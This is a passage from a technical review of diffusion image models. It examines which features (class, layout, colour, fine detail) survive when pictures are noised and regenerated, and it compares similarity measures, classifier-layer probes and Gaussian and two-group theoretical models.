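*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this ratio d/c for the average activations of different words. In GPT-2, the ratio was about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last layer, which gives cosines of 0.61 and 0.92. The match is only rough because averages over many uses of a word vary less than single uses do. The same problem occurs outside text. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found dominant units in every layer of a speech network except the input layer, with the most extreme in layers 22 and 23.

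Ethayarajh's remedy is to measure the baseline B_ℓ separately at each layer and subtract it. This puts unrelated pairs at zero but leaves the layers with different maximum values. For their synthetic grammar, where the overlap between two samples is simply the share of matching symbols, Kang and colleagues also divide by the remaining range. Applied to a probe's layers, their correction would be

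S̃_ℓ = (S_ℓ − B_ℓ) / (1 − B_ℓ)

Suppose two layers both give a similarity of 0.8, but their baselines are 0.6 and 0.1. Subtracting the baselines leaves 0.2 and 0.7, out of maximums of 0.4 and 0.9. Dividing by these maximums gives 0.50 and 0.78, and makes identical samples score 1 at both layers.

Baselines are especially important for the layer crossing, in which deep layers show more similarity than early ones at low noise and less at high noise. If an early layer has a baseline of 0.2 and a deep layer a baseline of 0, the early layer will score higher at full noise even though neither retains anything of the original. Standardising on a large reference set should bring the average baseline close to zero, but the peak of a skewed distribution can still be away from zero. Pairing each regenerated sample with a different sample's original, and summarising those similarities in the same way,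 would check the baseline directly. Pairing it with another original of the same class would also show how much of the similarity comes from the class alone.

Even corrected values don't have a common unit across layers. A score of 0.5 at two layers doesn't mean that half the edges and half the object survived, so the order of two curves is easier to interpret than the distance between them.

### Other ways to compare two samples

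The simplest alternative is pixel error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. It needs no second network, but *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) notes that it is often too sensitive to slight misalignments and fine noise that people don't notice. For example, shifting black and white stripes with pixel values of −1 and 1 by one stripe gives an error of 4 at every pixel, while replacing them with plain grey gives an error of only 1. Albrychiewicz and colleagues refine the measure by comparing low-resolution averages of the pictures, then separately comparing the detail that the averaging removed. This separates coarse from fine structure but not parts from whole objects.

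LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) also uses a neural network's intermediate layers. As *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) explains, LPIPS normalises the activations, applies learned weights to the channels, and combines the differences across positions and layers into one distance. Because it adds the layers together, a picture with new textures and the same object could get the same score as one with the same textures and a new object. Keeping each layer's contribution separate would avoid this, but LPIPS would then be another layer-by-layer measure with different weights.

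Researchers can also compare images using CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, or DINO, which learned from images without labels. They usually take one vector per image from the end of the network and compute the cosine between the two vectors. *One Model for All* (2025), which evaluates edited pictures of clothing, uses CLIP to compare meaning and DINO to compare structure and fine detail. Each network gives one score for the whole picture, which doesn't show which features account for the score. The cosines also need a baseline if the activations haven't been centred.

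Centred kernel alignment compares whole collections of samples. Let X and Y hold the centred activations at one layer for the originals and the regenerated samples, with one row per sample. In its linear form the measure is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A high value means that the samples have similar relations to each other in both collections. The measure suits comparisons between different networks, whose units don't correspond. Here the same probe processes both samples, so the units do correspond, and this measure discards that information. If every regenerated sample had exactly the opposite activations to its original, CKA would be 1 and every cosine would be −1. It also gives no score for an individual picture.

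Class agreement measures whether a classifier assigns the same label to both pictures. It is the most direct measure of whether the class survived, and it gives a simple percentage. However, it doesn't detect changes in features such as ears or textures, and it treats a change from one dog breed to another the same as a change from a dog to a sofa. The classifier also has to assign a label even when a picture is blurred or ambiguous. Logit similarity captures some of these gradations, but it can't replace class agreement because it depends on all 1,000 scores, while the label depends only on the largest, so the logits can change considerably without changing the label.

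### How well the measures match human judgement

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that pixel-based measures capture similarity of meaning poorly, LPIPS does better, and CLIP and DINO features match human judgements of meaning well. DreamSim, which combines three such networks, gives the best match on NIGHTS, a collection of human similarity judgements. DreamSim was tuned on NIGHTS, however, so the test favours it. Small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can still cause errors in both LPIPS and DreamSim.

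*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tests similarity measures on textures instead. It checks whether a measure rates two crops of a real texture as closer than a real crop and a synthetic one, using 10,000 random pairs for each comparison. DreamSim rated the real crops as closer more consistently than LPIPS and a third measure, DISTS. The test assumes that people would agree with that ranking, since they weren't asked to judge each pair.

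*CLPIPS* (2026) concludes that even recent measures do not fully reproduce human judgements for particular users or tasks, and retrains LPIPS on human rankings. Matching these judgements is difficult partly because "similar" has several meanings. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) addresses this with a measure that takes a text prompt.

These tests mostly concern people's overall impression of two pictures, so they don't establish that a classifier's early layers follow what people see as texture, or that its late layers follow what they see as the object. To test that, researchers could ask people separate questions about the textures, parts and objects in regenerated samples and compare the answers with each layer's similarity. For text, Timkey and van Schijndel come closest because they tested every layer against word ratings, though these covered single words rather than passages.

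### How the probe's training limits what it registers

A classifier learns the distinctions it needs to predict its labels. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a change of breed should clearly affect the late layers. ImageNet has no labels for individual people, so the late layers may hardly change if one face replaces another. Training also commonly includes mirrored copies of each picture with the same label, which teaches the classifier to treat left and right alike. A regenerated dog that faces the other way could therefore have low similarity to the original in the early layers and high similarity in the late ones.

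Sclocchi and colleagues repeated their measurements with three ResNets, an older family of convolutional classifiers, of different widths and depths. They found the same pattern, so it isn't specific to ConvNeXt. But all four networks were trained to predict the same ImageNet labels, which may have affected the result. Repeating the measurements with a network trained without labels, such as DINO, would test this. Using a network with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from the layered architecture alone.

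Mistral was trained to predict the next token, so its last layers are not necessarily its most abstract. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that the most abstract content lies in the middle layers of language models, so they repeat their analysis with only the first 15 layers. Depth therefore can't be a proxy for abstraction in the same way in both experiments.

The probe may also respond to flaws in the generated samples. An ImageNet classifier was trained on photographs, so a faint artefact that a viewer would overlook could change its activations. The similarity would then fall even if every feature of interest had survived. Comparing the activations of the regenerated samples, as a group, with those of ordinary photographs at each layer would reveal a systematic difference of this kind.

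## What ImageNet pictures keep and lose

Most of the evidence about photographs comes from an experiment that Sclocchi and colleagues published in *PNAS* in January 2025. They used a diffusion model that Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol had trained on ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. The model works directly on pixels, receives no class label and takes T = 1000 steps. As described in the previous section, Sclocchi and colleagues measured layer similarity with ConvNeXt Base, at every hidden layer and for the class scores.

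The paper reports averages over 10⁵ ImageNet samples in its text, but the caption of its main figure gives 10,000 images and refers to peaks instead of averages. The paper does not explain the difference, though the larger number may count each picture once per noise time. Either number is ample for an overall curve, but 10,000 images is only ten per class, which is too few to describe any single class.

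### How each depth responds to noise

Even light noise lowers the similarity of the early layers, which then falls smoothly as t grows. The similarity of the class scores barely changes until about t = T/2, where it drops sharply. Beyond that point the early layers are the most similar of all, which is the layer crossing. Their similarity is still falling, but the late layers' similarity has fallen below it.

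The crossing is surprising because, if noise simply erased features from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards, the early layers would be the least similar at every noise level, and no low-level features would be left by the time the class changed. A classifier doesn't produce a crossing automatically, since the similarity of the layers fell together in a control with two groups of artificial data. Kang and colleagues saw the order of the layers change again at heavy noise on 20 ImageNet pictures.

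If the model uses the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, the signal fraction at T/2, or step 500, is about 0.08. Each pixel value is then 0.28 times the original plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.96. In their follow-up, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data*, Sclocchi and colleagues averaged the similarity of the class scores over 10,000 pictures and placed the drop near 0.6T. The same schedule gives a signal fraction of 0.026 there, a third of the value at T/2, so the two papers' estimates of the transition agree only roughly. But the follow-up also found a sharp drop using the mean, so the sharpness doesn't come only from plotting peaks.

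Sclocchi and colleagues describe the result as a sudden fall in the probability of keeping the class, to nearly the level of chance. Their curves show the similarity of the class scores, a related but different quantity. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured the window of noise levels in which EDM2-XS, another ImageNet generator, settles the class of a picture. The window's location and shape differed systematically between classes, so T/2 is best read as a typical threshold rather than one that all pictures share.

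### Paws, ears and headlights

In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a dog turns into a jaguar that has the dog's paws and ears, so recognisable parts of the dog have survived. In another, a car turns into a sofa whose armrests have the shape of the car's headlights. This supports a slightly different claim, because only the shape and position of the headlights survived, and the model made them part of a different object.

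Selected examples like these show that such recombination can happen, but not how often, because Sclocchi and colleagues don't report how many pictures they looked through to find them. Viewers who see the original next to the new picture are also likely to notice resemblances and overlook differences. A blind test would be more informative. Researchers could crop the ears from a regenerated animal and ask people which of two originals they came from. People who guessed would be right half the time. The two originals should have similar colours so that people can't choose by colour alone.

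*A hidden hierarchy in AI image generation*, EPFL's summary of the research, describes the team as tracing features such as a leopard's eyes or a tiger's stripes through thousands of pictures. This overstates what the experiment did. The team measured layer similarities on thousands of pictures, but the evidence about eyes and ears comes only from the examples.

### Changing the classifier

Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the measurements with ResNet50, Wide ResNet50 and ResNet152. The correct label is among these networks' top five predictions for 95.4%, 95.8% and 96.0% of pictures, compared with 96.9% for ConvNeXt Base. As before, the class scores dropped sharply around T/2 and the early layers changed smoothly.

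The four classifiers shared training labels, and they all judged pictures from the same diffusion model. If that model tended to carry over colours or outlines more than an exact model would, the same excess would appear in all four classifiers' results.

### Do only large-scale features survive heavy noise?

Sclocchi and colleagues use the ImageNet result to reject the 2020 claim by Ho and colleagues that only large-scale features survive heavy noise.

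That claim rests on the branched faces, which Ho and colleagues did not compare with any numerical measure. The objection does not address the paper's second piece of evidence. While generating small CIFAR-10 pictures, Ho and colleagues repeatedly estimated the finished picture in a single step, and large-scale features appeared in these estimates first and details last. Each estimate is an average of the clean pictures compatible with the noisy one, so its blur at high noise suggests that those pictures differ in their details. However, an ear would also blur if every compatible picture contained it but its position varied by a few pixels.

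"Large-scale" could refer to size in the picture or to level of abstraction. *Exploring Diffusion Time-steps for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2024) offers a third definition: an attribute is coarse if altering it changes the pixels a lot. Coarse attributes in this sense provably withstand more noise. To see why, take a picture x_0 and an altered version y_0, and let d be the distance between them, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Someone who sees only a noisy picture and has to guess which of the two it came from will be wrong with probability

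Φ( −(d/2) · √(ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that the signal fraction is 0.08 and the alteration shifts 100 pixel values by 0.5 each. Then d = 5 and the guess is wrong 23% of the time. If it shifts 10,000 values by the same amount, d = 50 and the guess is practically never wrong.

By this definition, the 2020 claim is close to a theorem and consistent with the ImageNet result. Turning a leopard into a wolf of the same colour and pose may change the pixels less than turning a green background blue, in which case the species can disappear while the background survives. Sclocchi and colleagues have a good case against the stronger reading that heavy noise preserves the most abstract features.

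Even then, some abstract attributes may outlast an ImageNet class. The faces still shared gender and pose when the runs split at step 750, whereas the ImageNet pictures changed class around step 500 or 600. This may be partly because gender in portraits correlates with hair and outline, which cover many pixels. The faces may also have matched in gender by chance, since two unrelated faces have the same gender at least half the time, while two unrelated ImageNet pictures share one of the 1,000 classes about once in a thousand times.

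It is still disputed whether small local parts survive. The pixel calculation suggests that an ear should be harder to preserve than a broad patch of colour, yet Sclocchi and colleagues point to ears, eyes and a nose as parts that survive. Their layer similarities can't settle this, because a classifier's early layers respond to patches of colour as well as to fine edges. Much of the similarity that remains after the class has changed could come from colour and brightness in roughly the same places. For pictures that changed class, researchers could filter the broad patterns out of both the original and the regenerated sample, then check whether the two are still more similar in the early layers than unrelated pairs are.

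### Latent, transformer and flow-matching models

Many newer generators denoise a latent, a compressed version of the picture that a separate network expands at the end, instead of the pixels themselves. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the noise-then-denoise experiment on two of these generators, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3 medium. DiT-XL is a transformer trained on ImageNet. Stable Diffusion 3 medium is a text-to-image transformer trained by flow matching, in which the noisy state lies on a straight line between the picture and pure noise. The researchers added noise to pictures of golden retrievers, denoised them without a label or prompt, and used a ResNet-50 classifier to check whether the class had survived.

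The class changed abruptly in both models, near t = 0.5 for DiT-XL and very close to t = 1 for Stable Diffusion 3, where t = 1 is pure noise. The pixel error rose smoothly. For DiT-XL, Zhang and colleagues drew fresh noise 40 times at each of 40 noise levels. The standard error is 0.08 where half the runs keep the class, which is precise enough to show a jump, though the data come from a single class. The sampler they list for DiT-XL normally adds no noise during denoising, so the class may have survived slightly longer than it would with a random sampler.

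Zhang and colleagues expected the later threshold in Stable Diffusion 3 because it is the more powerful model, and they predict that stronger models will generally have later thresholds. The two time scales differ, however. In flow matching, x_t = (1−t)x_0 + tη, so the signal fraction is

(1−t)² / ((1−t)² + t²)

The linear schedule reaches a signal fraction of 0.08 halfway through, while Stable Diffusion 3 reaches it at t = 0.77 and reaches 0.026 at t = 0.86. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if both models lost the class at the same amount of noise. Stable Diffusion 3 also worked on 512 × 512 pictures instead of 256 × 256, and larger pictures stay recognisable under more noise per pixel. Comparing the models at equal signal fractions and image sizes would test the prediction more fairly.

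A transformer processes a picture as a grid of patches, and each patch normally uses information from all the others. To test what keeps the class intact, Zhang and colleagues also restricted each patch to neighbours within a set radius. The class then changed at a lower noise level, and that level rose towards the full model's as the radius grew. So a model can recover a golden retriever from moderate noise partly because it combines weak evidence from distant parts of the picture. The restriction isn't strict, since information can still travel from neighbour to neighbour through successive layers.

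The sudden loss of the class has support from latent, transformer and flow-matching models. Zhang and colleagues did not compare layers of the classifier, so the evidence for the layer crossing in photographs comes from only one family of pixel-space models. A smooth pixel error is compatible with a crossing but does not show that one occurred.

The crossing might not appear in every latent space. *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026) compares a pixel model with one that denoises features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. Both were given a class label and estimated the clean result from pure noise. A classifier recognised the class in 99.8% of the feature model's estimates but only 0.1% of the pixel model's. This shows how far apart the classes lie in each space, but it doesn't measure whether a class survives noise, because the models were given the label. The average DINOv2 feature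 of a class was recognisable for all 1,000 classes, while the average picture was recognisable for only 1% of them. If a change of class moves a sample a long way in feature space, the class should withstand more noise there, perhaps more than texture does. The latents of DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3 are closer to shrunken pictures, so they don't test this.

### Colour, layout, pose and identity

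Classifier layers mix many attributes, so some researchers test attributes one at a time. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, generated 250 pictures of cars with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a latent model, noised them for 350 to 490 of its 500 steps, and regenerated them. They used CLIP to label the colour, the size of the car and the background in each original and regenerated picture. Agreement between the labels fell for colour between steps 450 and 470, for size by 15% between steps 470 and 490, and for background by 25% between steps 480 and 490.

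Here the car's colour, a low-level feature, disappeared before the layout did. This fits the 2020 claim if "large-scale" refers to size in the picture, and it is a reason not to assume that all low-level features outlast higher-level ones. The order of the drops is more informative than their depth. For example, if 90% of the cars were on a road and the rest were split evenly between a city and a field, two unrelated pictures would have the same background 81.5% of the time, so agreement on background could never fall far. If the reverse runs also used the prompt, which specified a brightly coloured car on an empty street, it would have helped preserve some attributes more than others.

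In a second test, Li and Chen noised and regenerated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, this time using 100 steps. Agreement on gender fell from over 80% to roughly 50% between steps 80 and 84. Chance agreement would be 50% if men and women were equally common. An attribute other than the object's class can evidently change just as abruptly.

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports similar jumps with the branching variant. It completes the picture 60 times from each step of one Stable Diffusion 2 run and checks features such as whether a woman's blouse is white or dark. Each feature usually became fixed within a short interval, which differed between features.

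The evidence about pose and identity is less direct because it doesn't come from adding noise to a finished picture and testing what survives. *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (2025) looks for directions in which a small change to the noisy state alters a face. At 0.8T to 0.9T the strongest directions affected identity, gender, pose and age, and at 0.5T to 0.7T they affected glasses, gaze and colours. *CAST* (2026) finds that three recent text-to-image models, including FLUX.2-dev, establish the main layout within roughly the first 10–20% of denoising. Both results agree with the order in the car pictures.

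In *From Seeds to Semantics*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a partly denoised face whether the finished face would be smiling. With a deterministic sampler, these predictions were up to 14.4 percentage points more accurate than predictions from clean faces noised to the same level. The time at which an attribute becomes predictable during generation may therefore overstate how much noise it can survive.

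## Why coarse structure outlasts fine detail

When Li and Chen noised and regenerated pictures of cars, the background survived more noise than the car's colour, which covers fewer pixels. Gaussian data are the simplest case for explaining this, because every step of noising and denoising them has an exact formula.

### How much of one component survives

A Gaussian dataset splits into independent components, each with its own variance λ. Take one component with mean zero and value x_0 in the original. The noising formula gives x_t a variance of ᾱ_tλ + 1 − ᾱ_t. Given x_t, the original values that could have produced it also follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean

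E[x_0 | x_t] = √ᾱ_t λ x_t / (ᾱ_tλ + 1 − ᾱ_t)

With an ideal model, the original and the regenerated value x̂_0 are independent draws from this distribution, so they share only its mean. Their covariance is therefore the variance of this mean:

Cov(x_0, x̂_0) = ᾱ_tλ² / (ᾱ_tλ + 1 − ᾱ_t)

Both values have variance λ, and dividing by it gives their correlation:

ρ = ᾱ_tλ / (ᾱ_tλ + 1 − ᾱ_t)

Here ᾱ_tλ is the variance of the remaining signal and 1 − ᾱ_t is the variance of the noise. At a signal fraction of 0.5, the correlation is 0.99 for a component with λ = 100, which survives almost intact. The correlation falls to 0.50 for λ = 1 and 0.01 for λ = 0.01, where the component is almost completely replaced.

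The correlation falls to one half when ᾱ_t = 1/(1+λ). Under the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, this happens around step 27 for λ = 0.01, step 259 for λ = 1 and step 675 for λ = 100.

### From variance to spatial frequency

A photograph breaks down naturally into waves of different spatial frequencies. In *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation*, Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022) use the fact that the variance of these waves falls off roughly as 1/f^α, where f is the frequency and α is often about 2. With α = 2, a wave with ten times the frequency has a hundredth of the variance. If a wave that repeats 10 times across the picture has variance λ = 1, one that repeats once has λ = 100, and one that repeats 100 times has λ = 0.01.

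The added noise has the same variance at every frequency, so it obscures the finest waves first and the layout and broad areas of colour last. With α = 2, the frequency at which half the correlation survives is proportional to √(ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t)). If this frequency is 10 waves per picture at a signal fraction of 0.5, it is about 3 at 0.08.

While building a generator that blurs pictures and learns to reverse the blurring, Rissanen and colleagues worked out why coarse structure outlasts fine detail. Blurring shrinks the fine waves that make up a picture's detail, whereas ordinary diffusion hides them under noise.

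Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, solved the Gaussian case exactly for the deterministic sampler. They found that components appear in order of decreasing variance, each around the noise level where its remaining signal and the noise have equal variance, which is where ρ reaches one half. Their result also applies to components other than waves. They note that in portraits, gender, head orientation and skin colour have high variance, while glasses and hair texture have low variance.

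Their solution also shows how much the deterministic sampler overstates survival. The sampler multiplies x_t by a fixed factor, √(λ/(ᾱ_tλ + 1 − ᾱ_t)), instead of drawing a random value, so the correlation with the original is √ρ rather than ρ. At a signal fraction of 0.5, the correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.71 for a component with λ = 1, and from 0.01 to 0.10 for one with λ = 0.01. The order of the components stays the same.

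### Tests on trained models

Sander Dieleman's blog post *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024) popularised the idea that diffusion models of images generate frequencies approximately one after another, much as a language model generates words. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, tested it quantitatively. They compared a denoiser that sees only the noisy picture with one that also receives a feature Y, such as the picture's low frequencies. Let γ = ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t) be the signal-to-noise ratio, and let m(γ) and m_Y(γ) be the smallest average squared errors that the two kinds of denoiser can achieve. The information I that the noisy picture carries about Y then satisfies

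dI/dγ = ½ (m(γ) − m_Y(γ))

At noise levels where the gap between the errors is large, the picture quickly loses information about the feature as noise increases. This matters for the noise-then-denoise experiment because a feature can survive only while the noisy picture still contains information about it.

Pan and colleagues first supplied each frequency band separately, but the resulting curves overlapped heavily because the bands share information. They then added the bands one at a time, from coarse to fine, and measured only what each contributed beyond the coarser ones. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the coarse bands contributed at heavy noise and the finer ones at progressively lighter noise, as the Gaussian account predicts.

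There is similar evidence for latent models. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) reports that variance also falls rapidly as frequency increases in the latents of modern image and video generators. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) tracks a model's estimate of the clean result during generation and finds that the low frequencies settle early and the highest only at the end.

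None of this requires real pictures to be Gaussian. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, Wang and Vastola (2024) compared the scores that networks had learned with those of a Gaussian that has the dataset's mean and covariance, and found that the two were close at moderate to high noise. The Gaussian formula could replace the first 15–30% of the sampling steps with little loss of quality. At low noise, a mixture of several Gaussians matched the learned scores better.

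Behjoo and Chertkov tested the Gaussian prediction in the noise-then-denoise experiment. They computed the autocorrelation between original and regenerated pictures and compared it with the value for Gaussian data with the same covariance. The two agreed well when averaged over all of ImageNet or all of CIFAR-10, but not for single classes such as planes or trucks.

The good average fit mainly confirms how broad structure behaves, because an autocorrelation over whole pictures weights each component by its variance, and a few broad components dominate it. For example, with three components of variance 100, 1 and 0.01 and a signal fraction of 0.5, the weighted average of ρ is 0.985, even though the second component has lost half its correlation and the third nearly all of it.

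Behjoo and Chertkov also replaced the early, high-noise part of generation with the Gaussian calculation and used the network for the rest. On CIFAR-10 this worked fully only if the network took over at or above the noise level where pictures begin to change class. Quality declined when the network took over somewhat below that level, and the method failed when it took over at low noise. The Gaussian description therefore fails in the noise range where generation determines the class.

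### The order depends on the noise and the representation

Which features last longest depends on how the noise is distributed across frequencies. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) trained models with noise whose variance at each frequency is proportional to that of the data. The noise term in the formula for ρ becomes (1−ᾱ_t)λ, so λ cancels and every component has a correlation of exactly ᾱ_t. Coarse and fine waves therefore disappear together. They also define a process that reverses the usual order, so that fine detail outlasts layout.

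They report that equalised noise performs on par with standard noise, as measured by a version of FID, but the detailed results are more mixed. They tested two schedules, matching the average signal-to-noise ratio of the two kinds of noise at each step. With 1000 steps, equalised noise scored better on all three datasets under one schedule, though sometimes only slightly. Under the other, it was about equal on CIFAR-10 but worse on faces (10.37 against 6.59, where lower is better) and churches (24.05 against 20.09). A model can evidently generate reasonable pictures without going from coarse to fine, though it may lose some quality.

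The order in which frequencies disappear in the noise-then-denoise experiment therefore depends on the noise as well as the pictures. Running the experiment on the same photographs with both kinds of noise would show how much the choice of noise also affects the order in which other features, such as textures and classes, disappear.

Falck and colleagues also found that standard models reproduce fine detail less accurately. Using only the highest 5% of frequencies, a simple classifier told generated CIFAR-10 pictures from real ones 62.4% of the time for standard models and 51.6% for models using equalised noise, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute this to the models' assumption that each reverse step is Gaussian, which is less accurate when the added noise is large compared with a component's own variance. Fine detail in a regenerated picture may therefore differ from the original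 partly because of model error.

Which features survive also depends on the representation the model denoises. Pan and colleagues repeated their measurements on 485 ImageNet classes with three features: the class, a mask marking where the object is, and the edges inside the mask. In a pixel model, information about the mask withstood more noise than information about the class. In a model that denoises DINOv2 features, the class withstood the most noise, followed by the mask and then the edges, which contributed most at signal fractions of about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.15 respectively. This supports the previous section's suggestion that a class can last longer in a space where classes lie far apart.

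Each feature's contribution depends on which features the researchers supply first. When Pan and colleagues put the mask before the class in the DINOv2 model, the class still withstood more noise than the mask. Their estimates also rely on trained denoisers, which only approximate the smallest possible errors. The estimates are averages over the dataset, so they don't describe individual pictures.

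### What a Gaussian leaves out

A Gaussian distribution has no separate classes. The originals compatible with a noisy value always cluster around a single average, so denoising never requires a choice between two separate possibilities such as a leopard and a wolf.

The correlation falls gradually as noise increases. It equals ρ = γλ/(γλ + 1), where γ is the signal-to-noise ratio, so changing λ moves the curve to a different noise level but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic scale. For any component's correlation to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio has to drop by a factor of 81. With λ = 1 and the linear schedule, this happens between about step 100 and step 475. By contrast, the class scores of ImageNet pictures barely change for half of the noising process and then drop sharply.

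The layer crossing is less clear-cut. A component with more variance has a higher correlation at every noise level, so the curves of two single components never cross. The curves of layers that combine several components can cross. Suppose an early layer responds equally to components with λ = 100 and λ = 0.01, a deep layer responds only to λ = 1, and layer similarity is the average correlation. At a signal fraction of 0.9, similarity is 0.54 for the early layer and 0.90 for the deep layer. At 0.1, it is 0.46 and 0.10, respectively.

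Early classifier layers respond to both broad colours and fine edges, so spatial frequency could explain part of the crossing in photographs. A crossing alone therefore doesn't prove that the data consist of objects made of parts. But spatial frequency can't explain why the deep layer's similarity drops so suddenly.

### A random field without objects

Another difference is the distance over which changes in a picture tend to occur together. In their follow-up paper, Sclocchi and colleagues examined this in a Gaussian random field, a picture whose values vary randomly but resemble those nearby. The variance of the field's waves falls with their frequency κ as κ^(−a). The field has the same kind of long-range correlations as a photograph but no objects or parts.

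Each wave is an independent Gaussian component, so the survival formula applies to it. Signal and noise are equal at the cutoff frequency

κ* = (1/ᾱ_t − 1)^(−1/a)

Sclocchi and colleagues treat waves below the cutoff as fully recovered and waves above it as completely redrawn. Subtracting the original field from the regenerated one then cancels the coarse waves and leaves only those finer than κ*. These remaining waves correlate the changes at points up to about 1/κ* apart.

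More noise lowers the cutoff κ*, so the distance 1/κ* can only grow. With a = 2 and the linear schedule, the distance is about 3.4 times its value at a signal fraction of 0.5 by step 500, 17 times by step 750 and 157 times by step 1000, provided the picture is large enough. The full derivation assumes that a is smaller than the number of dimensions, so photographs, with two dimensions and an exponent near 2, are at the edge of its range. The distance grows whether or not that assumption holds.

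Numerical experiments confirmed the steady growth. The susceptibility, which measures how much of the field changes together, also rose until t = T, whereas in real text and images it peaks at an intermediate noise level. Sclocchi and colleagues conclude that spatial correlations in the data are not enough to produce this peak.

The control supports that conclusion for Gaussian fields, but it doesn't cover data that have classes but no hierarchy. The comparison with photographs is also indirect, because Sclocchi and colleagues measured changes in the field's own values for the Gaussian fields and changes in CLIP's representations of image patches for the photographs. Measuring both the same way would rule out CLIP as a contributor to the difference.

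Sclocchi and colleagues regard the frequency account and their hierarchical one as complementary. They consider frequencies a suitable starting point for describing the geometry of pixels, and use the hierarchy to describe meaningful parts such as the eyes, mouth and nose of a face. This division is reasonable, but the two accounts still make different predictions about whether small parts such as eyes can survive when the animal they belonged to does not, and the division doesn't settle that question.

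## Why the class changes suddenly when data fall into groups

When the data form two Gaussian groups, denoising must end in one group or the other, a split that doesn't arise with a single Gaussian. Suppose half the data are centred on +μ and half on −μ, where μ is a list of d numbers. Samples in each group scatter around its centre with standard deviation σ in every direction. The group represents the class.

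### The chance of returning to the same group

Noising moves the centres to ±√ᾱ_t μ and changes the spread around each centre to √(ᾱ_tσ² + 1 − ᾱ_t). Only the position along the line through the centres helps to tell the groups apart. Measured in units of the spread, each centre lies at a distance from the midpoint of

a = √ᾱ_t |μ| / √(ᾱ_tσ² + 1 − ᾱ_t)

An original from the + group lands at a + z on this line, where z is a standard normal draw. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a noisy sample at that position came from the + group is

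sigmoid(2a² + 2az), where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

An ideal reverse process generates a sample from the + group with this probability. Averaging over z gives the chance that a regenerated sample belongs to the same group as its original. The table also gives the steps of Ho and colleagues' linear schedule at which a takes each value, assuming that σ = 1 and the centres are at +1 and −1 in every coordinate, so that |μ| = √d.

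| a | Chance of returning to the same group | Step, 10 coordinates | Step, 1,000 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 98 | 682 |
| 1 | 77.5% | 476 | 826 |
| 0.3 | 54.1% | 682 | 960 |

With 10 coordinates, the switch from near-certain return to near-chance takes 584 steps. With 1,000 it takes 278 and starts much later.

### Why more dimensions narrow the switch

At a = 1 in the larger example, the signal fraction is 0.001, so the group shifts each coordinate by only 0.03 standard deviations. One coordinate is therefore weak evidence of the group, but a thousand small shifts in a consistent pattern combine to give a shift of one standard deviation. A sample's deviation from its group centre has no such pattern across coordinates. Its correlation with the regenerated value is only 0.001 by then, so the details within a group are lost long before the group itself.

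The signal fraction falls by a factor of 100 between a = 3 and a = 0.3, whatever the dimension d. Theorists often measure time as ½ ln(1/ᾱ_t), so the switch always takes ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units. The middle of the switch is at ln|μ| = ½ ln d, which moves later as d grows, from 3.5 with a thousand coordinates to 6.9 with a million. The switch's share of the process therefore shrinks, but only logarithmically.

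All this assumes that every added coordinate helps to separate the groups, which isn't always true. If two bird species differ only in a stripe above the eye, including more sky in the pictures doesn't move the two groups of pictures further apart.

The curve also falls fairly gradually. If the groups are far apart, the signal-to-noise ratio has to drop by a factor of about 30 for agreement to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is certain return. For the correlation of a single Gaussian component, the same fall took a factor of 81. The two cases differ more in their individual runs. With grouped data, each run ends in one group or the other, whereas a Gaussian component can end anywhere in between.

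### From one peak to two

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) interpreted the switch as what physicists call symmetry breaking, in which a system settles into one of several equivalent states, as a pencil balanced on its tip falls to one side. According to Li and Chen's summary, Raya and Ambrogioni followed a path of points at which the reverse process has no average pull in any direction, and found the noise level at which the path becomes unstable. They fully analyzed data consisting of two points and obtained partial results for other discrete data.

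With two Gaussian groups, the instability can be seen in the density of noisy samples. Let y be the position along the line through the centres, measured from the midpoint, and let a be the distance from the midpoint to each centre, both in units of the spread. The density along this line is proportional to e^(−y²/2) cosh(ay). The second derivative of its logarithm at the midpoint is a² − 1, so the midpoint is a peak when a is below 1 and a dip between two peaks when a is above 1.

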